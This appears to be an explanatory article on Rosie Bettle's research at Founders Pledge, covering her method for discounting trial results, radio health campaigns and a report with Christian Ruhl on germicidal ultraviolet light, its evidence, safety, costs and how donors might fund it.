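# Rosie Bettle and Founders Pledge's funding against catastrophic biological and AI risks

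## Rosie Bettle's role and research at Founders Pledge

Rosie Bettle is a researcher and grantmaker in global health and development. She joined Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, in March 2022 and has since moved to GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends grants. Most of her published work is about the health of people alive today in poor countries. The main exception is a late 2023 report on cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light, which she wrote with Christian Ruhl, then head of Founders Pledge's work on global catastrophic risks.

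Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. Members promise part of their proceeds to charity. The organisation advises them on where to give, publishes research on the question and runs its own grantmaking funds. In October 2026 it counted over 2,300 members in more than 50 countries, who had pledged more than $13.6 billion and given over $2 billion.

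Some of this research and money goes towards reducing global catastrophic biological risk, the risk of a natural, accidental or deliberate biological event severe enough to cause disaster worldwide. Such an event would be far worse than an ordinary flu season. An example is an engineered virus that spreads easily and kills a large share of the people it infects.

Bettle studied cognitive evolution before working in philanthropy, and her published research involved working with monkeys. She has a first degree in biological sciences from Oxford, a master's in human evolutionary biology from Harvard and a doctorate in biopsychology from the University of Michigan. Her focus is global health and development, according to the author note in Founders Pledge's *Replicability and Generalisability* and her profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with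 money and careers. In comments there, she describes co-managing the charity's Global Health and Development Fund. Ruhl managed the separate Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

The posts on that profile cover media campaigns, dental health, a measure of disease burden and the reliability of trials, but not AI risk. The closest to that topic is a comment on consciousness, in which Bettle sees a tension between firmly denying that AI systems are conscious and assuming that animals with very different brains are.

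GiveWell's *Our People* now lists Bettle as a senior program officer on the malaria vector control team, which works to stop the mosquitoes that carry the disease, and as the former Global Health and Development lead at Founders Pledge. In a podcast GiveWell recorded on 16 July 2025, Bettle said she had been at GiveWell for about eight months, so she moved around November 2024. Outdated author notes on the Founders Pledge site still describe her as a senior researcher there.

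### How much of a trial to believe

Bettle's *Replicability & Generalisability* (2023) is a guide for Founders Pledge's researchers on how much to discount the results of randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign a programme by lot and compare the people who got it with those who did not. Anyone who recommends charities has to predict what a programme will do in a place where nobody has tried it, and they usually start from the results of such a trial.

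The guide distinguishes what Bettle calls internal reliability from external validity. Internal reliability is whether the same researchers would find the same effect if they repeated the study exactly, while external validity is whether the effect would appear somewhere else. For example, even a flawless trial of vitamin tablets in a region where everyone lacks the vitamin is weak evidence that the tablets would help in a region where everyone gets enough of it.

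Most problems with internal reliability come from low statistical power. Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.2 on some scale, and a study is so small that it would detect an effect of that size only one time in five. By chance the researchers might measure 0.1 or 0.3, but only 0.3 would be statistically significant. Journals prefer significant results, so published estimates end up too high. Bettle cites surveys in which median power was about 36 per cent in psychology, 18 per cent in economics and 10 per cent in political science, compared with a conventional target of 80 per cent.

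Bettle estimates that researchers should multiply the reported figure by 0.5 to 0.6 for the median effect that Founders Pledge might use, though she stresses how much this varies. A small, noisy study may also get the direction of the effect wrong. She expects that to matter for at most 15 per cent of the trials Founders Pledge uses, and probably far fewer.

There is less evidence on external validity, although Bettle suspects it explains more of why some charities succeed and others fail. The guide relies on work by the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that the effect predicted from other studies typically misses a given study's result by about 99 per cent. Bettle treats this as an upper bound, since her method starts from an effect the researcher has already discounted. Because data is scarce, she asks researchers to reason from the mechanism by listing what the programme needs to work and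 checking whether the new place has it.

The adjustments multiply because each one acts on whatever the others have left. Bettle at first added them, until a reader of *A systematic framework for assessing discounts*, the forum version of the guide, pointed out that independent errors compound. The worked example there starts from a trial in which a radio campaign raised women's use of modern contraception by 5.9 percentage points. Bettle allows about 6 per cent for inflation through limited power and 15 per cent for women telling interviewers what they wanted to hear:

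1 / (1.06 × 1.15) = 0.82

That brings 5.9 points down to about 4.8. Moving the campaign to another African country takes off more. The women in the trial lived unusually close to clinics (20 per cent), the programmes might fit local culture less well as the charity expands (another 20), and a national campaign might have side effects that no trial could pick up (5):

1 / (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.05) = 0.66

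Adding those three figures instead would have given 0.69. The error is small here but grows with the number and size of the corrections. Applying both factors leaves about 54 per cent of the original result, or 3.2 percentage points. The word "discount" causes some confusion, because a "20 per cent discount" in this example means dividing by 1.2, while a "50–60 per cent" adjustment elsewhere in the guide means multiplying by 0.5 to 0.6. Bettle conceded to the same reader that a different word might be clearer.

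Bettle had drawn on the statistician Andrew Gelman's work on errors of size and direction. In a blog post titled *Replicability & Generalisability*, Gelman (2024) welcomed the guide as a practical use of those ideas. He added that the errors should be smaller where analysts have already adjusted their estimates towards a sensible prior expectation. Two experts who assessed the guide for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, were less positive. One thought it was too imprecise to use as it stood and would be better presented as a research note. The other, Max Maier, expected it to be a big improvement on taking trial results at face value but doubted that so many steps would work better than a crude rule such as halving every effect.

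Maier's doubt is partly justified, because all that work in the contraception example produced a result of 54 per cent, very nearly a half. But when Bettle used the method on a much weaker body of evidence, the result was far from a half.

### Programmes that trials can hardly test

That case was a radio campaign by Development Media International (DMI), a charity that broadcasts health messages in poor countries. Bettle had examined such campaigns in an earlier report, whose central argument is arithmetical. The number of lives saved per dollar is

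(N × B × E) / C

where N is the number of people reached, B the share who change their behaviour, E the fall in the risk of death for each of those, and C the cost. DMI's trial in Burkina Faso cost about $7 for each parent or pregnant woman it reached. Suppose 2 per cent of them take a sick child to a clinic when they otherwise would not have, and each visit cuts the child's risk of dying by one percentage point. That is one life for every 5,000 people reached, or $35,000 a life. Founders Pledge's minimum bar at the time was $38,571, the price at which saving a young child does as much good, on its reckoning, as handing out cash through the charity GiveDirectly. So a tiny effect is enough. The $7 also includes the expense of running the trial, and Bettle later added a note that a campaign without one costs much less.

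A tiny effect is also very hard to detect. DMI's researchers broadcast in seven areas of Burkina Faso and used seven others for comparison. Child deaths fell in both groups, and the researchers found no difference between the two. But they had designed the trial to detect a 20 per cent fall in mortality. Bettle thought a 5 per cent fall was realistic, if still optimistic, and calculated that the trial had between a 3 and a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. Because a radio signal reaches everyone in range, the researchers had to randomly assign whole areas instead of individuals. The sample was therefore, in an important sense, only fourteen areas, and interviewing more people in them would barely have helped.

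Bettle concluded that funders should put little weight on the trial's failure to find an effect on deaths and should look instead at behaviour, which the trial could measure better. Clinic records showed a 35 per cent rise in consultations for young children in the first year, shrinking to 16 per cent by the third. Funders can combine these figures with medical evidence on the effects of treatment to estimate deaths averted.

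This is reasonable, but it replaces the trial's main result with a secondary one, and a motivated analyst could do that with almost any disappointing study. Bettle recognised several of the dangers. The areas that received the broadcasts were worse off to begin with, so some of their improvement might have come anyway. Parents who visit a clinic because of a radio message may also be the ones whose children are less seriously ill. When Founders Pledge later applied the discounting method in full, it kept 30 per cent of the effect after adjusting for internal reliability and 54 per cent of that after adjusting for external validity, or 16 per cent overall. The rule of thumb of halving the effect would have kept about three times as much. Bettle reported that the programme then rated at four times the value of cash, down from twelve in an older Founders Pledge estimate, but still cleared the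 bar.

A commenter on Gelman's post complained that the discounting guide leaves out how long an effect lasts. The media report includes a rough estimate. For a family-planning campaign in Nigeria, Bettle gave a 70 per cent chance that the benefits stop when the broadcasts do, a 25 per cent chance that they fade over four years, and a 5 per cent chance that the campaign shifts a social norm and the benefits last eight years. She described these numbers as subjective.

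When a reader objected that media campaigns differ too much to judge together, Bettle agreed that funders should not "just fund mass media campaigns in general". The promising ones tell people something they do not know and badly want to know, in a place where they have the means to act on it. In *Mass media interventions*, a co-founder of NOVAH, a charity that uses radio drama to prevent violence against women in Rwanda, builds on Bettle's report and puts the cost of a fifteen-minute episode at under half a cent per listener. The co-founder is enthusiastic about such campaigns but accepts that an evaluation applies only to the content and setting evaluated.

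Modern slavery posed a harder problem, because there were hardly any good studies to discount. Bettle called a $657 cost figure for the work of the Freedom Fund, an anti-slavery charity, very optimistic. The figure rested on observational evidence and ignored the likelihood that other donors would soon pay for the best programmes anyway, in which case a new donor only speeds them up. Bettle leaned instead towards advocacy and technology: adding sanctions to weak slavery laws, pressing for wage floors, and above all finding ways to locate forced labour in supply chains. Without such methods, a company can plausibly claim it had no means of finding forced labour, which makes it hard for a government to punish the company.

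Bettle cited no trials supporting advocacy either. She based her case on leverage and on where money is already going, and presented it as work in progress.

### One report, two worldviews

*Germicidal Ultraviolet Light (GUV) and Disease Transmission Reduction* applies the same habits to a subject outside Bettle's usual field. Bettle and Ruhl call it a "cross-worldview investigation" because Bettle's research usually focuses on current generations and global health, and Ruhl's on global catastrophic risks. They write as "we" throughout, and the report's claims belong to both of them.

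The two outlooks seldom lead donors to fund the same things. Donors who put people alive now first judge a grant by the illness and death it prevents over the next few years, while donors worried about catastrophe judge it by how much it lowers the chance or severity of a disaster that may never come. For example, bednets against malaria and a treaty against biological weapons each serve only one of these goals.

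Germicidal ultraviolet light (GUV), short-wavelength light that damages airborne bacteria and viruses so that they cannot replicate, could protect against both everyday illness and catastrophic pandemics. Unlike a vaccine, it doesn't require anyone to identify the pathogen first. Lamps that a school installs against colds and flu would already be running when a new pandemic arrived. The everyday benefit could justify some of the cost even if no catastrophe ever came, and the added protection against catastrophe could justify spending more.

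The second part of that sum may be very large. Bettle and Ruhl recommend *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* (Kleinwaks et al., 2023), a report on indoor air, for comparing GUV with other methods. The report estimates that cutting the risk of a pandemic twice as bad as COVID by 1 per cent would be worth $200 billion. Kleinwaks and colleagues think it highly likely that their programme would cut the risk by more than that, but they are judging this rather than measuring it, and most of the value depends on it.

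GUV's everyday health benefits are less obviously cost-effective by the standards of global health, where it competes with malaria prevention. In a reply to *Are far UVC interventions overhyped*, the forum version of the report, a reader working with the health advocacy group 1Day Sooner suggested fitting lamps in tuberculosis clinics, but would still have directed a donor concerned only with tuberculosis to vaccine research or treatment. GUV can appeal to donors focused on global health and to those focused on catastrophic risk without being the first choice of either, and the case for it is strongest for someone who gives weight to both.

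Bettle and Ruhl meant the report as a starting point, and they end by recommending a search for specific funding opportunities. Its heading on the forum is "Medium Investigation", but the text calls it a shallow one. Bettle estimated lives saved per dollar for radio campaigns, but the report gives no such estimate for GUV. One reason is that Bettle and Ruhl did not know how much GUV would reduce the number of people who fall ill, although it removes germs from the air very effectively. This gap is much like the one between clinic visits and deaths in Burkina Faso.

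## Germicidal ultraviolet light and the evidence for it

Germicidal ultraviolet light stops bacteria and viruses from replicating by breaking bonds in their DNA or RNA. Water utilities have long used it, and some hospitals and schools have used it to disinfect air for most of a century. Their lamps usually emit light at 254 nanometres, which can painfully burn skin and eyes.

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometres. It may be safe to shine on people because proteins absorb it so strongly that very little gets past the dead cells on the surface of the skin or the film of tears over the eye. Bacteria and viruses are small enough for the light to reach their insides. In practice, "far-UVC" nearly always means 222 nanometres. Most researchers have used krypton-chloride lamps, which peak at that wavelength, because they have been the most efficient source (Görlitz, 2023, *Thoughts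 on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months*). Another wavelength in the band could prove better.

### Where the lamps go

A full-room system lights the whole room, including the people in it, so only far-UVC is suitable while the room is in use. An upper-room system, which conventionally uses 254-nanometre light, lights only the air above people's heads. It depends on fans, ventilation or body heat to carry germs up into the beam. An in-duct system puts the lamps inside the ventilation ducts, out of sight, and portable units do the same job with a fan.

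In-duct lamps can clean air only as fast as the ventilation moves it, and often far from the person breathing out the germs. The experts Bettle and Ruhl interviewed thought these lamps were much less effective than full-room or upper-room lamps. They could still help in a building such as a hotel, where the ventilation may carry germs from one room to another.

Bettle and Ruhl came to think that whether full-room or upper-room systems work better depends on the room. They had first assumed that full-room systems were better everywhere, because lighting more of the air ought to inactivate more germs. But light spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance from a lamp cuts the intensity to a quarter. In a tall hall, full-room lamps on the ceiling might inactivate fewer germs than a row of powerful upper-room lamps just above head height. Upper-room lamps don't suit low rooms, because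 they need a ceiling higher than about seven feet. Researchers in Bradford, England, planned to fit them in ten schools but fitted them in only two, because the other schools' rooms were unsuitable.

### A defence that needs no warning

GUV works on pathogens that nobody has identified yet, so it is particularly useful against a "stealthy" pandemic, one that spreads before anyone notices it. For example, an engineered virus that people pass on for weeks before they feel ill could infect much of a population before doctors saw anything unusual.

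GUV also has an advantage over some other preparations because installing the lamps doesn't require creating dangerous pathogens. Scientists sometimes justify experiments on pathogens enhanced to be more dangerous by saying that the work will help them develop vaccines and drugs.

An attacker who knew that a country relied on GUV might try to engineer a pathogen that resists it, though Bettle and Ruhl say it is unclear whether anyone could. They are less worried about resistance evolving naturally than they would be with drugs, because resistance to GUV would require changes to basic features such as the cell wall or the structure of the DNA. But some bacteria already resist ultraviolet light, and scientists do not fully understand how far-UVC inactivates microbes. Bettle and Ruhl therefore recommend GUV as one of several layers of protection.

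They also discuss a proposal to give far-UVC lamps an emergency mode that would exceed normal exposure limits during a severe pandemic. Upper-room lamps would gain less from such a mode, since air currents limit how quickly germs reach the beam. Somebody would have to notice the pandemic before switching the mode on, so it would not help much against a stealthy one.

### Why a hundred air changes may not be much better than twenty

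Researchers compare ways of cleaning air in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the number of times per hour that fresh air would have to replace the room's air to have the same effect. One air change removes only about 63 per cent of the contaminants, because the incoming air mixes with the old air, and a second brings the total to about 86 per cent. American buildings typically get one or two air changes an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least five. Bettle and Ruhl cite estimates of 24 to 100 eACH for upper-room systems and 128 to 322 for full-room far-UVC, though the far-UVC figures are for some pathogens in ideal conditions.

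A simple model of infection, the Wells–Riley equation, shows how much the difference matters:

P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt / Q)

P is the probability that a person in the room becomes infected. I is the number of infectious people there, q is the number of infectious doses each of them breathes out per hour, p is the volume of air a person breathes in per hour, and t is the time in hours. Q is the flow of clean air in cubic metres per hour, which is the room's volume multiplied by the eACH.

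For example, if one infectious person breathes out 25 doses an hour and each other person breathes in half a cubic metre of air an hour for two hours, Iqpt is 1 × 25 × 0.5 × 2, or 25 cubic metres per hour. In a room of 150 cubic metres with 2 eACH, Q is 300 cubic metres per hour and the risk of infection is about 8 per cent. The table also shows two higher rates of air cleaning, and a second case in which Iqpt is a hundred times greater because the pathogen is far more infectious or people stay far longer.

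| Air cleaning | Risk when Iqpt = 25 | Risk when Iqpt = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 eACH | 8.0% | over 99.9% |
| 24 eACH | 0.69% | 50% |
| 128 eACH | 0.13% | 12% |

In the first case, going from 2 to 24 eACH prevents about 73 infections per thousand people, and increasing it to 128 prevents fewer than six more. Upper-room lamps at the bottom of their estimated range would therefore provide nearly all the benefit. In the second case, the extra air cleaning makes a large difference. This is one reason to think far-UVC's advantage might be largest in the pandemics that people concerned with global catastrophe worry about.

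The equation assumes that germs are evenly mixed through the room, but they aren't when two people talk face to face. Full-room far-UVC does light the air between them, but Kenneth Wood and Ewan Eadie, two ultraviolet researchers whom Bettle and Ruhl interviewed, doubted that it could stop close-range infection. Bettle and Ruhl concluded that stopping it would probably take much more power than regulators are likely to permit.

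### Guinea pigs and a chamber in Leeds

The best evidence for upper-room GUV that Bettle and Ruhl had in 2023 came from tuberculosis wards. Researchers let guinea pigs breathe air from the wards and compared how many became infected with and without the lamps. In one experiment, Escombe and colleagues found that the lamps cut infections by 77 per cent. Mphaphlele and colleagues found a reduction of about 80 per cent using a different method. A big strength of these studies is that they measured actual infections, but they did not test transmission through close contact, because the guinea pigs were kept in a separate enclosure from the patients.

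A wider collection of upper-room studies that Kowalski compiled in 2009 was less encouraging, with a median reduction in infections of 39 per cent. The lamps prevented nearly all infections in ideal conditions but did relatively poorly in difficult ones.

Bettle and Ruhl's report gives two ranges for how much upper-room systems reduce infection: 60 to 80 per cent in a comparison table, and "very roughly" 35 to 80 per cent in the discussion of the evidence. The wider range fits the evidence better because it includes Kowalski's median. Bettle and Ruhl guess that full-room far-UVC would reduce infection by 70 to 90 per cent, which is a modest improvement if upper-room systems achieve 60 to 80 per cent but could be a large one if they achieve only 35.

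For full-room far-UVC they had no infection data, so they relied on a test in a room-sized chamber in Leeds. Eadie and colleagues continuously sprayed the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* into the chamber, with ordinary ventilation of three air changes an hour. Five far-UVC lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4 per cent compared with ventilation alone. At a lower setting, which kept exposure within international guidelines, the reduction was about 92 per cent.

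*Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, a Works in Progress article by a researcher at the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, converts the higher figure into 184 air changes an hour. When bacteria keep arriving at a steady rate, their concentration is inversely proportional to the total rate of air cleaning, so adding 184 air changes to a baseline of 3 reduces it to 3 / (3 + 184), or 1.6 per cent, of its original level. By the same calculation, the 92 per cent reduction is equivalent to only about 35 air changes, which is within the estimated range for upper-room lamps. Much of far-UVC's apparent advantage therefore depends on how bright the lamps are allowed to be.

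The article also describes the 98.4 per cent result as within safe limits, but Bettle and Ruhl say this only about the lower setting. The two sources probably use different limits. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists used to recommend no more than 23 millijoules per square centimetre of 222-nanometre light over eight hours, but has since raised the limit to 160 for the eyes and 479 for the skin.

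*Staphylococcus aureus* is harder to inactivate than influenza viruses or coronaviruses, so the lamps might work better against these viruses. But the Leeds researchers counted live bacteria in an experiment that could not measure infections. Bettle and Ruhl tentatively assume that infections would fall about as much as the bacteria did, but say this might be wrong.

They also quote a much broader estimate, that fitting GUV in American public buildings could cut the spread of respiratory viruses across the population by 30 to 75 per cent. But their footnote shows that this estimate, from the air-safety report by Kleinwaks and colleagues, is for a whole programme of air-quality measures. It also appears to compare that programme with having no such measures, although most buildings already have some ventilation. Adding GUV alone would have a smaller effect.

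### Trials in care homes

Since Bettle and Ruhl wrote, researchers have published results from trials of GUV in care homes, where residents spend nearly all their time indoors and respiratory infections are often fatal. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) reported the first large randomised trial in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*. They fitted conventional lamps to the walls and ceilings of corridors, dining rooms and other shared areas in four homes in South Australia. They divided each home into two zones and ran the lamps in only one zone for six weeks, then switched all the lamps off for two weeks before swapping the zones. They ran seven of these cycles over about two years.

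There were 248 infections without the lamps and 227 with them. The infection rate was 9 per cent lower with the lamps, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 23 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. A second analysis, which tracked how infections accumulated week by week, found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 per cent. In a later article, *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, Shoubridge and Rogers (2026) emphasise the second result and estimate that similar lamps across Australia could prevent about 23,000 infections and 90 deaths a year.

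The second analysis deserves less weight because the researchers decided on it after the pandemic had forced them to extend the trial. As with the radio campaign in Burkina Faso, Bettle had to decide how far to trust a secondary result after a disappointing main one. Here too the trial was too small for the effect being studied. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of infections, but a reduction of a tenth would be worth having in a care home.

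Even so, the most favourable end of the main result's confidence interval, a 23 per cent reduction, is well below the 35 per cent at the bottom of Bettle and Ruhl's range. This may be partly because the bedrooms had no lamps and residents and staff moved freely between zones. But those conditions are normal in a care home, so a realistic forecast has to include them.

Far-UVC did much better in a Danish trial, perhaps implausibly so. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ordinary homes with one that had lamps in its common rooms and another that had them in its bedrooms too. After adjustment for age, the rate of infections treated in hospital was 88 per cent lower in the home with lamps only in the common rooms. It was 31 per cent lower in the home with more lamps, a difference that was not statistically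 significant.

The home with more lamps had a smaller reduction than the 88 per cent seen in the other, which is odd if the lamps were the cause. Each group had only one home, so any peculiarity of that home could look like an effect of the light. Staff cleaned the common rooms daily in the home that did best, for example, but weekly in the other one with lamps. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and they also counted urinary tract infections, which often come from a person's own bacteria. One of the affiliations on the paper is UV Medico, which made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call for a randomised trial.

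Such a trial was already under way in Nova Scotia when Bettle and Ruhl wrote, and they interviewed its leader, Kenneth Rockwood. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan. The researchers randomly assigned "neighbourhoods" of 18 to 36 residents to get far-UVC lamps or identical-looking lamps that gave only visible light. Neither residents nor staff knew which lamps they had. The main outcome was the number of respiratory viruses confirmed by swab, a more reliable measure than symptoms or hospital records.

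The trial was nearly too small, as such trials often are. After a year it had 178 participants and only 30 infections, and Nix and colleagues calculated that they would need between 470 and 968 people, even before allowing for infections clustering within neighbourhoods. They expected to recruit at most 250. So they added a third home, extended the trial by a year and switched to brighter lamps, which the higher American exposure limits now allowed. Research Nova Scotia (2023), the provincial research funder, contributed another $1.1 million.

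The trial finished on 1 May 2025 with an enrolment of 550, according to a January 2026 version of its registry record (reproduced in Syfrah, 2021). Rockwood's team does not appear to have published the results. The results would be the best evidence yet on whether far-UVC prevents infections in people, although residents spent only three or four hours a day in the rooms with lamps. Another randomised trial of ultraviolet devices is taking place in French nursing homes, and *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for it.

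Blueprint Biosecurity reached a similar view of the evidence in its report on far-UVC, released as a preprint in March 2025 after two years of work. As the Works in Progress article summarises it, laboratory results are promising, but convincing data from real buildings are missing. Blueprint proposes that researchers first establish what dose real rooms need and study the light's biological and chemical effects, then run large randomised trials. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for these trials, since competitors could use the same results to sell their own lamps.

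Good trial results may not be enough to get far-UVC widely adopted. In *Lighting The Way*, a commentary on the Blueprint report, Huang (2025) points out that hospitals make little use of other disinfection technologies, such as ultraviolet robots and hydrogen peroxide vapour, despite strong evidence that they work. Huang blames fragmented regulation, complicated operation and a lack of lasting funding, and expects far-UVC to face the same obstacles.

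### Skin, eyes and the air itself

The evidence on skin is fairly reassuring. In laboratory tests, 222-nanometre light did not increase the kind of DNA damage that can lead to cancer, while 254-nanometre light did. But a lamp without a proper filter also emits longer wavelengths, which can redden the skin. Less is known about eyes. Most of the studies that Bettle and Ruhl found used rodents, and nobody had followed people long enough to learn whether years of exposure cause cataracts. People with dry eyes or unusually sensitive skin might react differently from the average volunteer.

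Bettle and Ruhl subjectively estimate a roughly 15 per cent chance of a health problem serious enough to stop the spread of full-room far-UVC. The estimate covers only problems that are discovered and provoke a strong enough public reaction, so it is not quite the probability that the lamps are harmful.

Justen's *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* describes far-UVC as safer than conventional upper-room systems, which is true for a person standing in the beam. But a well-installed upper-room system keeps people out of the beam, so Bettle and Ruhl rate it as the lower risk overall. Accidents with upper-room systems do happen, causing painful but temporary burns. Installing far-UVC lamps in the upper part of the room might be the safest arrangement for skin and eyes.

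The newer trials add little evidence about whether the lamps cause harm. Shoubridge and colleagues reported no harm from the conventional lamps. The Danish researchers collected questionnaires about harm from far-UVC but dropped them because the data were poor. The Nova Scotia team planned to check residents daily for reddened skin and inflamed eyes, so its results should be more useful.

Indoor pollution worried Bettle and Ruhl more than skin damage did. Light at 222 nanometres splits oxygen molecules in the air, which produces ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs. Ozone also reacts with vapours from sources such as cleaning products to form other pollutants, including fine particles. Conventional mercury lamps typically produce no ozone, though modelling suggests their light can create some other pollutants.

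Jose Jimenez, a co-author of one such modelling study, drew attention in 2022 by suggesting that this pollution might cause a similar number of deaths to those GUV prevents from COVID. Jimenez assumed that lamps in 1 per cent of American indoor spaces would prevent 1 per cent of deaths from COVID and flu, or about 1,300 a year. Bettle and Ruhl objected that lamps in the busiest 1 per cent of spaces, such as schools and airports, could prevent far more. Each infection avoided there also prevents the later ones it would have caused, while pollution does not spread from person to person. They still took the concern seriously, especially for poorly ventilated rooms.

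Few measurements have been made in real buildings so far. Kristensen and colleagues found ozone levels too low for their instrument to detect, but these readings were preliminary, and the team plans to publish fuller measurements from occupied homes separately. Better ventilation or filters would reduce the problem but add some cost. Görlitz suggests that lamps nearer 230 nanometres would produce less ozone.

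Far-UVC also damages plastics. In a 2023 study of materials from bus interiors, some became discoloured and more brittle, stretching up to 26 per cent less before they broke. The researchers simulated about six years of use, but with the lamps on for only 10 to 15 minutes after each hour of driving. Lamps that run all day could do more damage, which would matter most in places with a lot of expensive equipment, such as hospitals. Kleinwaks and colleagues thought the damage might be negligible over the normal life of most products, and Bettle and Ruhl were unsure. Upper-room lamps largely avoid this damage because there is little plastic near the ceiling.

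### What it costs

Bettle and Ruhl call upper-room GUV the most cost-effective way to clean indoor air at present. Their main figures come from an unpublished study, which put the cost of one air change per hour at $14.44 with GUV and $135.91 with ventilation. A reader of the forum version objected that these figures are incomplete without the size of the room. One air change in a concert hall involves far more air than one in a bedroom. If both figures refer to the same room, GUV is still about nine times cheaper, but nobody can use them to estimate the cost of fitting out a school.

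The same reader also found a problem with the report's estimate that improving the air in all American buildings would cost $120 billion to $420 billion. The cited source covers only public buildings, which may account for only a small part of the places where people infect each other.

Far-UVC lamps were more expensive than conventional ones in 2023, but their price was falling quickly. Bettle and Ruhl thought they might eventually be cheaper once installation is included, because they can be installed where ordinary ceiling lights go. Extra ventilation to remove ozone and replacements for damaged plastics could offset some of that saving.

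## How Bettle and Ruhl advise donors to fund it

Since Bettle and Ruhl could not estimate how much good a donation to GUV would do, they used impact multipliers to compare the funding options. An impact multiplier is a feature that makes one option do more good per dollar than another. In global health, for example, a dollar usually does more good among the very poor than among the rich, so a donor who knows nothing else about two charities should pick the one working in the poorer place. The effects of several multipliers can be multiplied together if they are separate, so an option that does three times as much good for one reason and twice as much for another does six times as much overall.

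Bettle and Ruhl advise donors funding GUV to avoid backing one wavelength before the evidence supports it, use advocacy to influence government spending, change research incentives instead of choosing research projects, start in rich countries, and put public trust before speed. They had too little information to quantify any of these recommendations, so they offer them only as guidelines.

The guidelines sometimes conflict, and without numbers donors can't settle the conflict. For example, one of the report's examples of a good incentive is a plan by 1Day Sooner to reduce the risk for companies that invest in far-UVC, but that plan favours one wavelength, contrary to the first guideline.

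### Governments, companies and rich countries

Bettle and Ruhl argue for advocacy because governments could pay to improve the air in all American public buildings, which even the largest philanthropists could not. They put total annual funding for research on GUV's safety and efficacy at between $500,000 and $5 million, whereas the Biden administration's 2021 plan for pandemic preparedness came to $65.3 billion. They took the plan's $3.1 billion for protective equipment and safer buildings, halved it twice, and guessed that $775 million might have gone to GUV. The plan did not mention GUV and never went ahead, so the real figure might well have been zero. Still, a small change in a budget of that size would be worth far more than everything donors were spending. Large health charities such as the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation are also targets for advocacy.

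Incentives matter because donors rarely have the expertise to tell which of several lamp designs will work. Rather than choose a design, a donor could guarantee companies' promises to buy lamps once they become cost-effective, which would assure manufacturers of customers. Donors could also offer prizes for technical breakthroughs, match corporate research funding, or pay companies that install far-UVC and share their data.

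Bettle and Ruhl advise donors to start in rich countries, which reverses the usual advice in global health. They take their reasons from *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*: other countries tend to copy American standards, rich countries can afford to refit buildings first, their citizens fly more and so spread more disease, and their spending should bring prices down for everyone else. The advice applies mainly to full-room far-UVC. They are less sure that it applies to upper-room lamps, which poorer countries could install easily.

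### From advocacy to single studies

Bettle and Ruhl most recommend paying think tanks and advocacy groups to press governments for a large programme of studies on how much GUV reduces infection in real buildings. They rank market incentives and journalism below this, but not against each other. They think paying for individual safety or efficacy studies is reasonable, but probably among the least effective options.

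Bettle and Ruhl want a large programme because small studies of transmission often fail. In a talk they cite, Don Milton listed the usual problems: the lamps are too weak, people catch infections elsewhere, the treated and untreated groups mix, or there are too few participants. In some school trials in the mid-twentieth century, for example, the classrooms had lamps but the children shared a school bus that did not. The care-home trials had similar problems.

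A government could avoid much of this by using places it already controls, such as barracks, submarines and veterans' hospitals. Bettle and Ruhl strongly object to using prisons, because prisoners cannot meaningfully consent. Public funding would also show that GUV is not just a project of donors with a particular worldview.

Bettle and Ruhl would fund transmission studies before safety studies. They think good evidence of benefit would attract more money for safety research than good evidence of safety would attract for transmission research, though they are highly uncertain about this. The order may not matter much, since a large trial can monitor both transmission and safety, as the one in Nova Scotia set out to do.

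Journalism could make policymakers aware of GUV and the public more comfortable with it. Bettle and Ruhl cite an earlier Founders Pledge grant to the news site Vox, for reporting on bioweapons, as a success. GUV could become a partisan issue, as vaccines did, so they suggest that donors include outlets that readers see as centrist or centre-right.

A commenter on the forum version, who helped write *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, was surprised that single studies ranked so low. The field is small enough that its experts are well known, and a donor who cannot judge a research protocol could ask one of them. The commenter's personal experience also made them pessimistic about lobbying for GUV research, but they conceded that nobody had yet made a concerted, heavyweight attempt. They acknowledged a bias, since their organization, 1Day Sooner, regularly applies for philanthropic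 research funding.

How these options compare depends on what studies cost. The first version of *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimated that a single clinical project would cost about $20 million and a programme of several would cost $200 million. These figures are rough, and Rethink Priorities' *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks Revised* describes the first version as misleading or mathematically underspecified in several places.

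A donor with $1 million could pay for a twentieth of a $20 million trial. Spending the money on advocacy would be better if the advocacy had more than a one in twenty chance of persuading a government to pay for the whole trial. For the $200 million programme, the threshold would be one in two hundred. These low thresholds make the ranking plausible, but the calculation holds only if the government would otherwise have spent the money on nothing useful. Nobody knows how likely the lobbying is to work.

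Some useful studies are also much cheaper than a clinical trial. UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) reports that Blueprint Biosecurity is giving about $1 million to two teams, one at the University of Nebraska Medical Center and the other from Emory University and Virginia Tech. They will test far-UVC on the droplets and particles that people breathe out, whereas earlier laboratory work mostly used artificial sprays. Both will study influenza, and the Nebraska team will also study the virus that causes COVID. The studies won't show how many infections the lamps prevent, but they should help researchers decide how bright the lamps should be in a larger trial. Bettle and Ruhl rank this kind of direct funding near the bottom.

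### Was far-UVC overhyped?

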